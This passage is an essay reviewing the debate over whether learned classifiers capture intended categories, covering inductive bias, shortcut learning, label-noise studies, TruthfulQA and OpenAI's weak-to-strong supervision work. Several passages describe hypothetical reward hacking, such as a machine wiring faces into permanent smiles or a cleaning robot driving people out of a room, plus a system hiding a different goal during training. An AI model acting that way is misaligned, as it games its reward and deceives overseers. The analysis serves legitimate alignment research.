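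Hibbard had asked for a machine that recognizes people's emotions as accurately as any human. In that exchange, Yudkowsky suggested "classify in the same way humans do" instead, since "accurately" implies that the right answer is a feature of the picture. Hibbard agreed that this was better and based his argument on consensus. He argued that people depend on one another's classifications all the time, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to agree with people if it is rewarded for agreeing. He expected some ambiguous cases, but thought hardly anyone would call a molecular smiley a human being.

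Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. He uses the title to describe simple words, such as "smile" or "good", that a designer expects to specify all the behaviour they want. He thought the 2004 revision had the same flaw as the original, because a machine rewarded by human agreement might mass-produce whatever it put in the same category as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

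### The argument by its premises

Yudkowsky's case rests on four premises:

- Being able to tell two inputs apart does not settle whether they belong in the same category.
- A finite set of correctly labelled examples fits many categories.
- Which of those categories a learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the examples equally well.
- Greater power does not by itself give a learner the bias that its makers want.

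A short program can tell two digital photographs apart by checking whether any pixel differs. Classifying them requires a rule about which differences matter, and that rule is not in the pixels. Hibbard was right that a simple network can learn to separate smileys from faces, but someone first has to think of smileys and include them in the training set with the label "no".

Counting shows that finite examples fit many categories. There are 2³ = 8 possible images of three black-or-white pixels. A category either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2⁸ = 256 categories. If someone labels five of the eight images, 2³ = 8 categories agree with all five labels. Four of those categories include any given unlabelled image and four exclude it, so the labels alone give no guidance on images outside the training set. *Magical Categories* applies the same count to black-and-white images 256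 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) categories.

Yudkowsky's illustration uses two datasets. In the first, a person has labeled three smiles "plus" and eight other things "minus", including frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The second has eleven unlabeled items, including a fourth smile, more frowns and cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. The person wants only the fourth smile to count as a plus, but a rule that also labels the two molecular smiley faces "plus" fits the first dataset equally well. All 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways of labeling the second dataset "plus" or "minus" are compatible with the labels on the first.

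Most of the 2,048 categories are implausible, and no working classifier would learn one that includes, say, frowns and galaxies but not smiles. This is due to inductive bias, which comes from the network's design, its initial parameter values, the training procedure and whatever it learned earlier.

Bayes' rule shows why more examples of the same sort leave that preference alone. Let A be the category "human smile", B the category "human smile or molecular smiley", and D the labels in the first dataset. Then

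P(A|D)/P(B|D) = P(A)/P(B) × P(D|A)/P(D|B).

Both categories give the correct label for every photograph, so the last factor is 1. A million photographs of ordinary life therefore leave the learner's odds of A over B unchanged.

The absence of smileys is evidence, however, if the learner assumes that the positive examples are a random sample of the whole category. If a third of the category would be smileys under B, a run of twenty human smiles is (3/2)²⁰, or about 3,300, times more probable under A. Ordinary classifier training doesn't draw this inference, because its loss scores only the label for a given input, not how the input was selected. The inference would be unsafe here anyway. Nobody could photograph a molecular smiley in 2001, so its absence from a photograph collection is weak evidence about the category.

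The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), with a made-up colour word. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examined it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examined it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence therefore supports both the prediction that an emerald first dug up in 2030 will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

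Grue can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the words one starts with. Goodman showed this by defining *bleen* the other way round, as blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2030, otherwise bleen", so for them green would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman's own solution was to trust the words that people have successfully used for predictions in the past, which he called entrenched. That test favors "smile" over "smile or molecular smiley". But entrenchment depends on human habits, which a network that starts from random parameters doesn't have.

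This is close to Hibbard's appeal to consensus. Consensus settles the right answer for a molecular smiley. But the learner also has to find out what the consensus is about cases nobody has shown it, and for that it needs either the human habits or a record of them. A language model has such a record in the vast amount of human writing it learns from. I think this makes Hibbard's position stronger than it was in 2006, at least on what a machine could learn.

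Hibbard also argued that people are reinforcement learners, that people agree on classifications, and that a superintelligent reinforcement learner would therefore agree with them. The first two steps show that some reinforcement learner can acquire human categories, but not that every powerful one will. He insisted that reinforcement learning is a type of problem and not a particular algorithm, so nobody could refute him by pointing at one bad algorithm. This protects the proposal from the tank story but leaves open whether the algorithm engineers end up using will have the right bias.

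For some cases, there is no consensus for a classifier to learn. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to continue her tube feeding. A machine trained on photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have learned what to do about her, because nobody then was on life support and the considerations that divided her family had not affected anyone's labels.

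However, the premises support a weaker conclusion than the line about the planet. A planet-sized network could fail in the same way as a small one, and nothing in the examples would prevent that, but it would not necessarily fail, because size may itself change the bias.

### The tank detector that probably never existed

In Yudkowsky's telling, the US Army wanted a network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then tested it on another 100 they had held back. It classified all of those correctly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers' photographs of tanks came from cloudy days and those without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Every label was right, and the test couldn't catch the error because the held-out photographs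 followed the same pattern.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of contradictory retellings. The tanks appear under cloud in some versions and in sunshine in others. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, blamed the way the film was developed. One textbook describes morning and afternoon shadows, another author describes plywood and real tanks, and others describe American and Russian tanks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a legend in a 1992 article, but Hubert retold it without that word in a book the same year.

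Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did work on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and neither he nor their 1964 paper mentions a failure. Related reports describe a processing step that removes absolute brightness, which would have made the weather hard to learn. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* says the story probably came from a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about early work of this kind at a conference in the 1960s. *Detecting Tanks*, which also doubts the story, notes that even the earliest written versions call it a legend or possibly apocryphal, and that nobody who worked on such a project has come forward to clarify what happened.

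People also tell a newer story about a network that learned to separate wolves from dogs by looking for snow. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues built that classifier in 2016, but they trained it badly on purpose, to test whether an explanation tool would help people notice the fault.

Yudkowsky wrote that the tank story might or might not be fact, and his argument doesn't depend on it. The story does leave a false impression of how often a classifier relies entirely on an irrelevant cue. The Dreyfus brothers drew a broader lesson from it, that a network must share "size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization" with the brain to generalize as we do, which makes size one of five requirements.

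### Shortcuts in real networks

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The paper gives the example of a three-layer network trained on pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons changed places, it classified them by location and called the stars moons.

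An earlier experiment by Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, classify objects by shape or by surface texture. The two usually go together in those photographs, so a rule based on either one fits the labels. The researchers made pictures in which they conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people classified by shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, did so about 22% of the time. The researchers then trained the same network, without changing its size, on versions of the photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The network's figure rose to about 81%.

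In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) studied how much chance affects which rule a classifier learns. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. All the copies scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the spread was more than ten times as wide. The copies had learned rules that worked almost equally well on ordinary photographs but not on altered ones, so their scores on the ordinary test gave no basis for choosing between them.

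Their opening example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average, so early cases grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately. Growth is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. In the first case, each early patient infects three others on average, and the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak. In the second, each early patient infects 1.4 others, and the predicted peak is about 4.5%. A health minister could distinguish the two epidemics by measuring how long a few patients stay infectious, but not by counting early cases more precisely.

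### More variety and larger models

The same remedy works for classifiers when the new examples break the coincidence. A few photographs of an empty office with the lights on would make "lights on" a worse fit than "person present". The two versions of Yudkowsky's example happen to show this. In the 2006 message, the negative examples were dogs, cats, boats and a car, so a rule that accepted any human face, smiling or not, would have fitted as well as the intended one. The 2008 version replaces the dogs with frowns, so that rule no longer fits.

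A classifier can avoid learning some wrong categories without counterexamples in its training data. For example, RetinaFace mostly ignored the illusory faces that Hamilton and colleagues showed it, though it had not been trained on such pictures. But adding animal faces to the training set extended its category to more things that resemble faces, which Hibbard would not have wanted.

Having the right exceptions in the data isn't always enough. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In 4,555 of the training pictures, waterbirds were on water or landbirds were on land, and in the other 240 the bird was on the wrong background. The researchers gave these exceptions extra weight, so that errors on them counted more. Even so, models well beyond the size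 needed to fit every training picture had a lower average error on new pictures than smaller models, but a higher error on birds with the wrong background. Their explanation is that a large model can rely on the background and memorise the 240 exceptions, while a smaller one can't memorise them all and has to use the bird itself. Discarding enough ordinary pictures to balance the two kinds reduced the problem, even in large models.

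By contrast, Alan Pham and colleagues (2021) later found that under ordinary training, without extra weight for the exceptions, larger models did no worse on the hardest groups and sometimes did better. On the bird pictures, larger models that had already been trained on other images improved consistently. The difference between the results suggests that extra parameters help when they carry something useful from earlier training, but can hurt when they mostly give the model room to memorise.

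Evidence from much larger networks is also encouraging in part. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues (2023) trained a vision model with 22 billion parameters on about four billion images and tested it on the pictures in which shape and texture conflict. It classified them by shape 87% of the time, much closer to people than to ResNet-50. This is consistent with the premise that greater power doesn't *by itself* supply the intended bias, since the design and the training data had changed along with the size. But it contradicts a literal reading of Yudkowsky's planet, under which there should have been no improvement.

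*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Ruixiang Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite result for language models. The researchers wrote prompts with a few labelled examples and planted an irrelevant word in the examples that had one of the labels. They then put the same word into test questions with a different correct label. Larger models were more likely to answer with the label that the word had appeared with. A model that is better at finding patterns in a prompt will also find accidental ones, which are common when the prompt has only a handful of examples.

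In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yiwei Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models that had learned from a large share of the public web. They started with questions about real photographs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept the errors that came from a misleading association. This gave them 124 kinds of association, each with one real picture and ten synthetic ones, for a total of 1,364 multiple-choice questions. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly, a score that is low partly because the researchers had picked questions that a leading model got wrong. After further training on synthetic examples of other associations, a model reached 78.4% on kinds it had not seen. Shortcuts therefore persisted despite an enormous increase in scale, but a modest amount of well-chosen data removed many of them. Developers have released several generations of models since, so 37.1% should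 not be taken as the accuracy of current models.

Together, these results count against both of the confident positions of 2006. Scale shifts the bias unevenly, though often towards the human one. I would expect a much larger network to be less likely to mistake lights for people if it had already seen many offices, but I would not expect much improvement from a larger one trained only on this office.

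### Noses and the most facelike image

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks that such errors have turned out smaller than Yudkowsky led people to expect. He had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out a single component can ruin the result. For example, a machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent moment, repeated forever. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But networks that learn to produce faces from photographs don't leave out noses, and almost none of the portraits on a website of computer-generated people looked odd in that way. Leaving out the dislike of boredom, she suggested, is a mistake an adult makes when writing down human values from memory, much as a child drawing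 a face from memory leaves out the nose, and nobody now plans to build machines that way.

She called the distance between the intended goals and the learned ones *d*, and noted that it shrinks with more data. She allowed for one large exception, a system that develops some other goal and hides it during training. Her example doesn't test a second exception, inputs unlike the training data. More photographs make a network more accurate on the kinds of faces that occur in photographs, but they reduce the gap elsewhere only if the network's bias is right. The generator's portraits were all ordinary, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat a molecular smiley.

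Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He meant that a network can learn what typical faces look like and still, when optimized to produce the most facelike image possible, generate something that no person would call a face.

Readers disagreed about what that request means. The website used a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. One reader took "most facelike" to mean the most typical output, set all the generator's random inputs to zero, and got a normal face. Others said Soares must mean the picture that gets the highest score from a network that judges faces. Several of them expected that picture to be horrifying,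 though one admitted he hadn't tried it.

Grace's defenders answered that generators sample, producing faces roughly as often as such faces occur, and that nobody uses them to search for the picture with the highest score. Her claim that learned models of faces leave nothing important out can be true even if a thorough search would find pictures that the models score wrongly.

The other side accepted the description of generators but denied that it helps. People want a machine to know what is good so that it can choose good plans, and choosing the best of many plans is a search for a high score. Similarly, an essay writer needs to recognize an excellent essay, and someone who can only produce typical essays won't write one. If the scoring has errors anywhere, a wide search is likely to find them, because a bad plan with a mistakenly high score looks like a very good plan. A system can reduce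 this risk by staying close to typical plans, but then it gives up unusual plans that might have been better.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made a deeper objection. He denied that an agent has to search for whatever most strongly activates its own concepts. Somebody who wants a friend does not look for the being that would most strongly trigger their sense of "friend". Such a search would probably fool human brains too. In recordings from face-selective neurons, images produced by a search program excited the cells about as strongly as faces do. Yet people live among other people and don't spend their days looking at such images, which is some evidence that a flawed recognizer need not ruin the agent that has it.

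Ronny Fernandez, who had asked Soares for his view, pointed out a difference between faces and values that seems to me more damaging to Grace's analogy. People label faces almost perfectly. They are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan will turn out well, and a machine trained on their judgements would learn to give high scores to plans that only look good.

### Knowing, answering and pursuing

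Much of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one: that a system can represent the intended category, that it outputs that category, and that it pursues it. Grace's portraits are evidence about what a system can represent, whereas Soares was worried about what it would pursue. Hibbard's claim that a superintelligence would not be fooled was also about what it could represent, while Yudkowsky was asking what would trigger its reward.

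A network trained on the bird pictures can represent the bird internally and still classify by the background. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson (2022) took networks that had learned to rely on the background and retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, on a small set of pictures in which the background gave no clue. Accuracy on the hardest group of birds rose from about 75% to about 93%, so the earlier layers had already contained most of what was needed to recognize the bird.

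A system can classify correctly and still pursue the wrong thing when one part supplies the answers and another supplies the reward. In Hibbard's 2001 design, fairly simple machines produce the recognizer, and engineers then fix it in place. The later superintelligence could understand that a smiley is not a happy person, and the hard-wired recognizer would still reward it for making smileys. The 2004 revision partly repairs this because recognition keeps improving, but the improvement depends on a signal of human agreement that the machine could learn to produce by other means. Yudkowsky made a related point to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, in the discussion of his essay. He said that a machine that clearly distinguishes smiling from happiness makes a proposal to reward smiles worse, because the machine will go on pursuing smiles.

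Readers still disagree about which of the claims Yudkowsky was making in 2008. His defenders say that he always expected a superintelligence to understand human values but not care about them. But *Magical Categories* calls the real problem "one of communication", of conveying category boundaries that no training set can fully mark out. On that reading, the machine pursues the wrong thing because nobody managed to teach it the right one, and progress in teaching categories from examples ought to be encouraging. Yudkowsky also mocks the idea of training a network to play chess from won and lost games. DeepMind's AlphaZero came fairly close to that in 2017, when it learned from the results of games against itself, although it also searched ahead through possible moves.

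Near the end of the same essay, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard a perfect smile detector, one that accepts every expression Hibbard would call a smile and rejects everything else. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was strong enough, Yudkowsky wrote, it would wire their faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. A simpler example is a cleaning robot connected to the firm's camera and rewarded whenever the camera reports an empty room. Even if the camera is never wrong, the robot could earn its reward by driving everybody out.

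## When larger models copy label errors and when they correct them

A classifier that fits its labels perfectly is wrong wherever the labels are wrong, so a larger network can correct label errors only if its predictions differ from the wrong labels. Researchers have found some networks that do this and others that copy the errors, and the pattern of the errors explains much of the difference.

### Random errors and the most frequent label

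Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, measured how much random label noise a network can tolerate. They kept the number of correctly labelled images fixed and added increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 for each correctly labelled image. Even at that level, a four-layer network designed for images classified 91% of clean test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one.

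When α = 100, every 101 labels on images of a 7 include one that is certainly correct and 100 random ones, about ten of which are also 7 by chance. So 7 appears about 11 times and every other digit about 10 times. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when a network's scores match these frequencies, which gives 7 a score of 10.9% and each other digit 9.9%. A network with these scores has low confidence but is still marked correct, because the test counts only the highest score.

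The network needs enough labels to detect such a small lead. Among *N* labels on one kind of image, the right digit leads any particular wrong one by about *N*/(1 + α), and that lead varies by chance by roughly √(*N*(1 + 0.2α)/(1 + α)). For the lead to be twice the chance variation, *N* must be about 4(1 + α)(1 + 0.2α). At α = 100, this is about 8,500 labels, of which 84 are certain to be correct. In this rough calculation, the number of correct examples needed grows linearly with α. Rolnick and colleagues measured a slightly steeper rise. They needed 2,000 correct examples at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50 to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST.

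Larger networks usually tolerated the label noise better. At α = 100, a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, classified only 40% of the digits correctly.

Rolnick and colleagues then biased the noise. With 20 added labels per correct one, they made some wrong digits more common than others, until the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two digits were almost equally frequent, and then it collapsed. At an exact tie, the labels don't distinguish the right digit from the wrong one, so one would expect the network to be right about half the time. The experiment did not go past a tie, but by the same reasoning, accuracy would fall towards zero if the wrong digit became more common than the right one, because the network would learn the wrong digit.

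The wrong labels in these experiments depended only on the digit, so every 7 had the same chance of each label. Suppose instead that annotators label every 7 with a bar through its stem as "4" and every other 7 correctly. If a tenth of 7s have a bar, 90% of the labels on 7s are right. A network that can't detect the bar will classify all 7s as 7, but one that can will learn that barred 7s are 4s. For a network to correct the errors, the right label has to be the most frequent one within every type of input it can recognise, and a larger network recognises more types.

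### Wrong labels in ImageNet

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied label errors made by real annotators. An algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, often used as a test set, because a trained network's predictions cast doubt on their labels. Five paid workers then compared each flagged image's original label with one the algorithm proposed, without knowing which was which. For 1,428 images, a majority chose the proposed label.

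Each of these 1,428 images has an original label that conflicts with a known right answer. The researchers ran 34 existing networks on the images and scored each network against both the original and the corrected labels. The table shows results for five of the networks.

| Network | Matched the original, wrong label | Matched the corrected label | Rank on original labels | Rank on corrected labels |
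|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-152 | 15.3% | 70.5% | 5 | 16 |
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |

NASNet-large, one of the highest-capacity networks, reproduced the wrong label three times as often as ResNet-18. None of the networks had trained on these images, so they could not have memorised the wrong labels and had apparently learned a pattern in annotators' mistakes instead. Even so, NASNet-large gave the corrected label for two thirds of the images.

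The ranking reverses only on these 1,428 images. They make up only about 3% of the validation set, so correcting their labels left the networks' ranking on the whole set largely unchanged. Northcutt and colleagues simulated a test set with a higher share of label errors by removing correctly labelled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 in corrected accuracy once the correctable errors reached about 9% of the images.

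The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of size. AlexNet, an old and weak network, came last on the corrected labels, so less capacity does not always help. The researchers also tested a ResNet-50 from a different software library. It ranked 28th on the corrected labels, while the version in the table, which has the same design, ranked second, so something other than size can change a network's rank by 26 places. The selection of images may also have favoured some networks. A ResNet-50 supplied the predictions behind the proposed labels, and a network that tends to give similar answers would have an advantage. The researchers saw the same trend on CIFAR-10, but with only 18 images.

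The fairest comparison is among the five ResNets from one library. As they grow from 18 layers to 152, the share of wrong labels they reproduce rises at every step, from 6.5% to 15.3%, with most of the increase between 18 and 34 layers. Northcutt and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Larger networks may fit the annotators' habits more closely, or developers may have chosen the networks' designs and settings based on their scores on these same images.

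### Larger language models against wrong labels

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues looked for individual examples on which a larger language model does worse than a smaller one. They trained five sizes of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and tested them on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether a film review is positive, and whether two questions mean the same thing.

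Two models of the same size that differ only in the random seed of their final training disagree on about 8% of examples, so comparing one small model with one large one would have shown little about the effect of size. The researchers therefore trained 50 models of each size and measured how often each size got each example right. To estimate how many differences would appear by chance, they also compared two mixed groups, each half small models and half large ones. After subtracting the chance differences, they found that the largest size was less accurate than the smallest on at least 1 to 4% of examples, depending on the task, although it was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate overall.

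One of the researchers then checked the labels on the examples where the small models were nearly always right and the large ones nearly always wrong. He mixed in ordinary examples so that he wouldn't know which kind he was judging. About 10% of the labels in the first group were wrong, compared with 5% or fewer among the ordinary examples. More were also debatable.

These wrong labels show the opposite effect of size from the ones in ImageNet. Zhong and colleagues counted a model as right when it matched the given label, so where that label was wrong, the small models had reproduced an error and the large ones had rejected it. The film reviews and paired questions have only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong label there means giving the right answer. Some of the larger models' apparent failures were therefore corrections. This covers only a small part of the group, since between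 55% and 66% of its labels were correct and the larger models got those examples wrong. No one searched for wrong labels that only the larger models had reproduced, so the experiment can't establish which effect of size is more common.

BERT was pretrained on a large amount of text before it was trained on these tasks, whereas the ImageNet networks learned mostly from ImageNet's own labels. This may be why the results differ, since pretraining can provide information about what a positive review looks like that doesn't come from the task's labels.

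### Imitating flawed text

A model can also learn errors from general text. A language model learns to predict the next word of existing text, so the actual next word is its training label. Where people usually write something false, the most frequent label is false.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested language models on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the misconception is that you will get arthritis. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the model with 6 billion parameters was 17 percentage points less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. This was partly because small models often gave answers too vague to be false. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose among fixed answers,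 and they did better on ordinary trivia questions of the same form, so the misconceptions also contributed to the gap.

The trend did not last. Meta's first LLaMA models, from 2023, rose from 33% truthful at 7 billion parameters to 57% at 65 billion. The best model in the original study, GPT-3, had reached 58%, but only with a prompt that told it to be careful about the truth. GPT-3 could therefore already produce some of the correct answers, and the prompt affected whether it did. Text on the web includes both popular myths and corrections of them, and a model that can tell the two apart can imitate either.

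In 2022 Ian McKenzie and colleagues offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse, and they awarded 11 of the 99 entries. One winning task used arguments such as "If John has a pet, then John has a dog. John has no dog. Therefore John has no pet." Arguments of this form are valid, but people often reject them, and larger models rejected them more often than smaller ones did. The organisers classed this as unwanted imitation. They gave different explanations for most of the other winning tasks, for example that the model completed a familiar phrase despite an instruction not to.

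Jason Wei and colleagues soon ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times the computing power of the largest model in the contest. Performance fell with model size and then rose again on six of the tasks, and kept falling on only four. Wei and colleagues suggested that medium-sized models are just capable enough to do an easier, wrong task instead, while the largest can also do the intended one.

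So a downward trend across a few model sizes is poor evidence about the next size up. But these reversals don't show that scale removes systematic label errors in general, because the flawed text was mixed with better text, and nobody had trained the models further on labels that consistently rewarded the false answer.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) deliberately ran that kind of training to learn whether people could supervise a system more capable than themselves. No such system was available, so they used a small language model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then took a much larger model that had already learned from general text and trained it further on those labels, a step called fine-tuning. They scored the larger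 model, the student, against the correct answers.

They compared the student with its supervisor and with a ceiling, which is the same large model fine-tuned on correct answers. Their measure is

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

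The students nearly always beat their supervisors, by amounts that varied a great deal with the task:

- On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%.
- On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker and almost nothing when it was much weaker. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share.
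- In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

In a smaller experiment with ImageNet, the supervisor was AlexNet, which had 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% and a stronger one reached 64.2%. But the stronger student had a higher ceiling, so it recovered only 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that ceiling, while the weaker student recovered 58% of its own gap. A larger student can therefore give more correct answers and still fall further short of what it could achieve with correct labels.

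Burns and colleagues also measured how often the students repeated the supervisors' mistakes. Larger students did so less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. This is the clearest evidence that scale can help a model avoid copying systematic errors. The mistakes were systematic because they came from the supervising model's limits rather than from random noise.

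The student still copied errors from its supervisor. When it was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. It seems to have first used the labels to identify the task and later learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

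The researchers reduced the copying by changing the loss to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical recovery on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, the new loss rewards confident disagreement whether the student is right or wrong, and on some tasks the change made no difference or hurt performance.

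### Errors that are easy to predict

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the pattern of the supervisor's errors while keeping their number the same. One test used simple classifiers that take a language model's internal features as input. The supervisor received only some of the features and the student received all of them, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's answers. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

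In another experiment, the labels on the longest questions were flipped. Length is easy for a model to detect, and the student models learned these errors much faster than they learned a real supervisor's mistakes.

In the most extreme version, the researchers included in every question a sentence stating the supervisor's opinion of the answer, and they trained the student on labels that always agreed with that opinion. Students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with roughly 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence reward, they recovered about 5%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks. The student was as capable as before and had the same earlier training, but it could now fit every label by simply repeating the stated opinion.

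Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic for two reasons. Large language models have learned a lot about how people think and write, so human errors may be easier for them to predict than a small model's errors. The models had also been trained on text that included correct human answers, whereas a system that outperforms people may have no written examples of such performance to learn from.

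EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the basic experiment in 2024 with openly available models. The student models also usually did better on language tasks than the models that supervised them, but the changes EleutherAI tried in the training method did not consistently improve on ordinary training.

### The dispute over 28 points of error

In Zack Davis's 2024 fictional dialogue about AI risk, one character asks why biased human ratings would do more than a little harm, given that neural networks tolerate label noise. The usual answer, from a list of dangers Yudkowsky published in 2022, is that human raters make systematic errors, and a system trained on their ratings will learn those errors too.

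In the comments, Alex Turner cited Rolnick's experiments and OpenAI's as evidence that this is not an obviously fatal problem. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Rolnick's experiments supported Yudkowsky. The researchers had never let a wrong label become more common than the right one, and Wentworth estimated from their graph that accuracy was about 50% when the two were equally common. Yudkowsky was worried about cases in which the raters' usual answer is wrong.

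Turner objected that frequently mislabelling one digit as another is already a systematic error, and that it had barely affected accuracy. Wentworth answered that this is expected when the test counts only the label the model scores highest. Turner pointed out that accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily as noise increased, even though the right label was always the most common, so Wentworth's explanation could not be complete. Rolnick and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both points. Random labels roughly cancel out in each batch of examples and leave a weaker signal, so noisy training needs more data even when the right label is far more common than any other.

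Wentworth has the stronger argument on the central question. Rolnick's results only cover errors that leave the correct label as the most common one, so they give no reason to expect classifiers to tolerate other errors.

The argument about OpenAI's results depended on an estimate Wentworth made from the published graphs. He considered a supervisor that is right 60% of the time. When the supervisor is right, the student disagrees with it about 10% of the time, which adds 6 percentage points of error. When the supervisor is wrong, the student agrees with it about 70% of the time, which adds 28 points. The student is then wrong on 34% of questions, and Wentworth attributed 28 of those 34 points to copying the supervisor's errors.

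The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied that this assumes the larger model would have answered all those questions correctly if it had not copied. Some questions are hard for both models, and two models trained separately on correct answers will also make many of the same mistakes. Agreement on a wrong answer is therefore not enough to show copying. One also needs to know how the larger model would have done if trained on correct labels.

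The recovered gap gives a rough estimate of how much of the student's error comes from the weak labels. In Wentworth's example, the student is 66% accurate, 6 points better than its supervisor. If those 6 points are a quarter of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels, the ceiling is 84%, and the weak labels lowered the student's accuracy by 18 points. If they are half of the gap, the ceiling is 72% and the loss is 6 points. Both shares are in the range that Burns and colleagues report for language tasks. So the weak labels probably account for between a sixth and a half of the student's 34 points of error, and copying can't explain more than that unless the labels also helped in some other way. This is well below Wentworth's estimate but still a large loss.

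Turner stressed that larger students copied label errors less. nostalgebraist agreed about the trend but thought part of it reflected the larger students' greater ability, since abler models make fewer mistakes that could match anyone else's. He thought the appendix on easily predicted errors gave the best reason to doubt that the main results would carry over to other labels.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected that developers could usually keep accuracy from falling as students grow by stopping training at the right time. He thought accuracy might still level off because they would have to stop so early. In his view, the result depends on how quickly a model learns the task compared with the errors, and on how both speeds change with scale. No one in the discussion had measurements of those speeds for human errors.

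### Why a student may fail to copy

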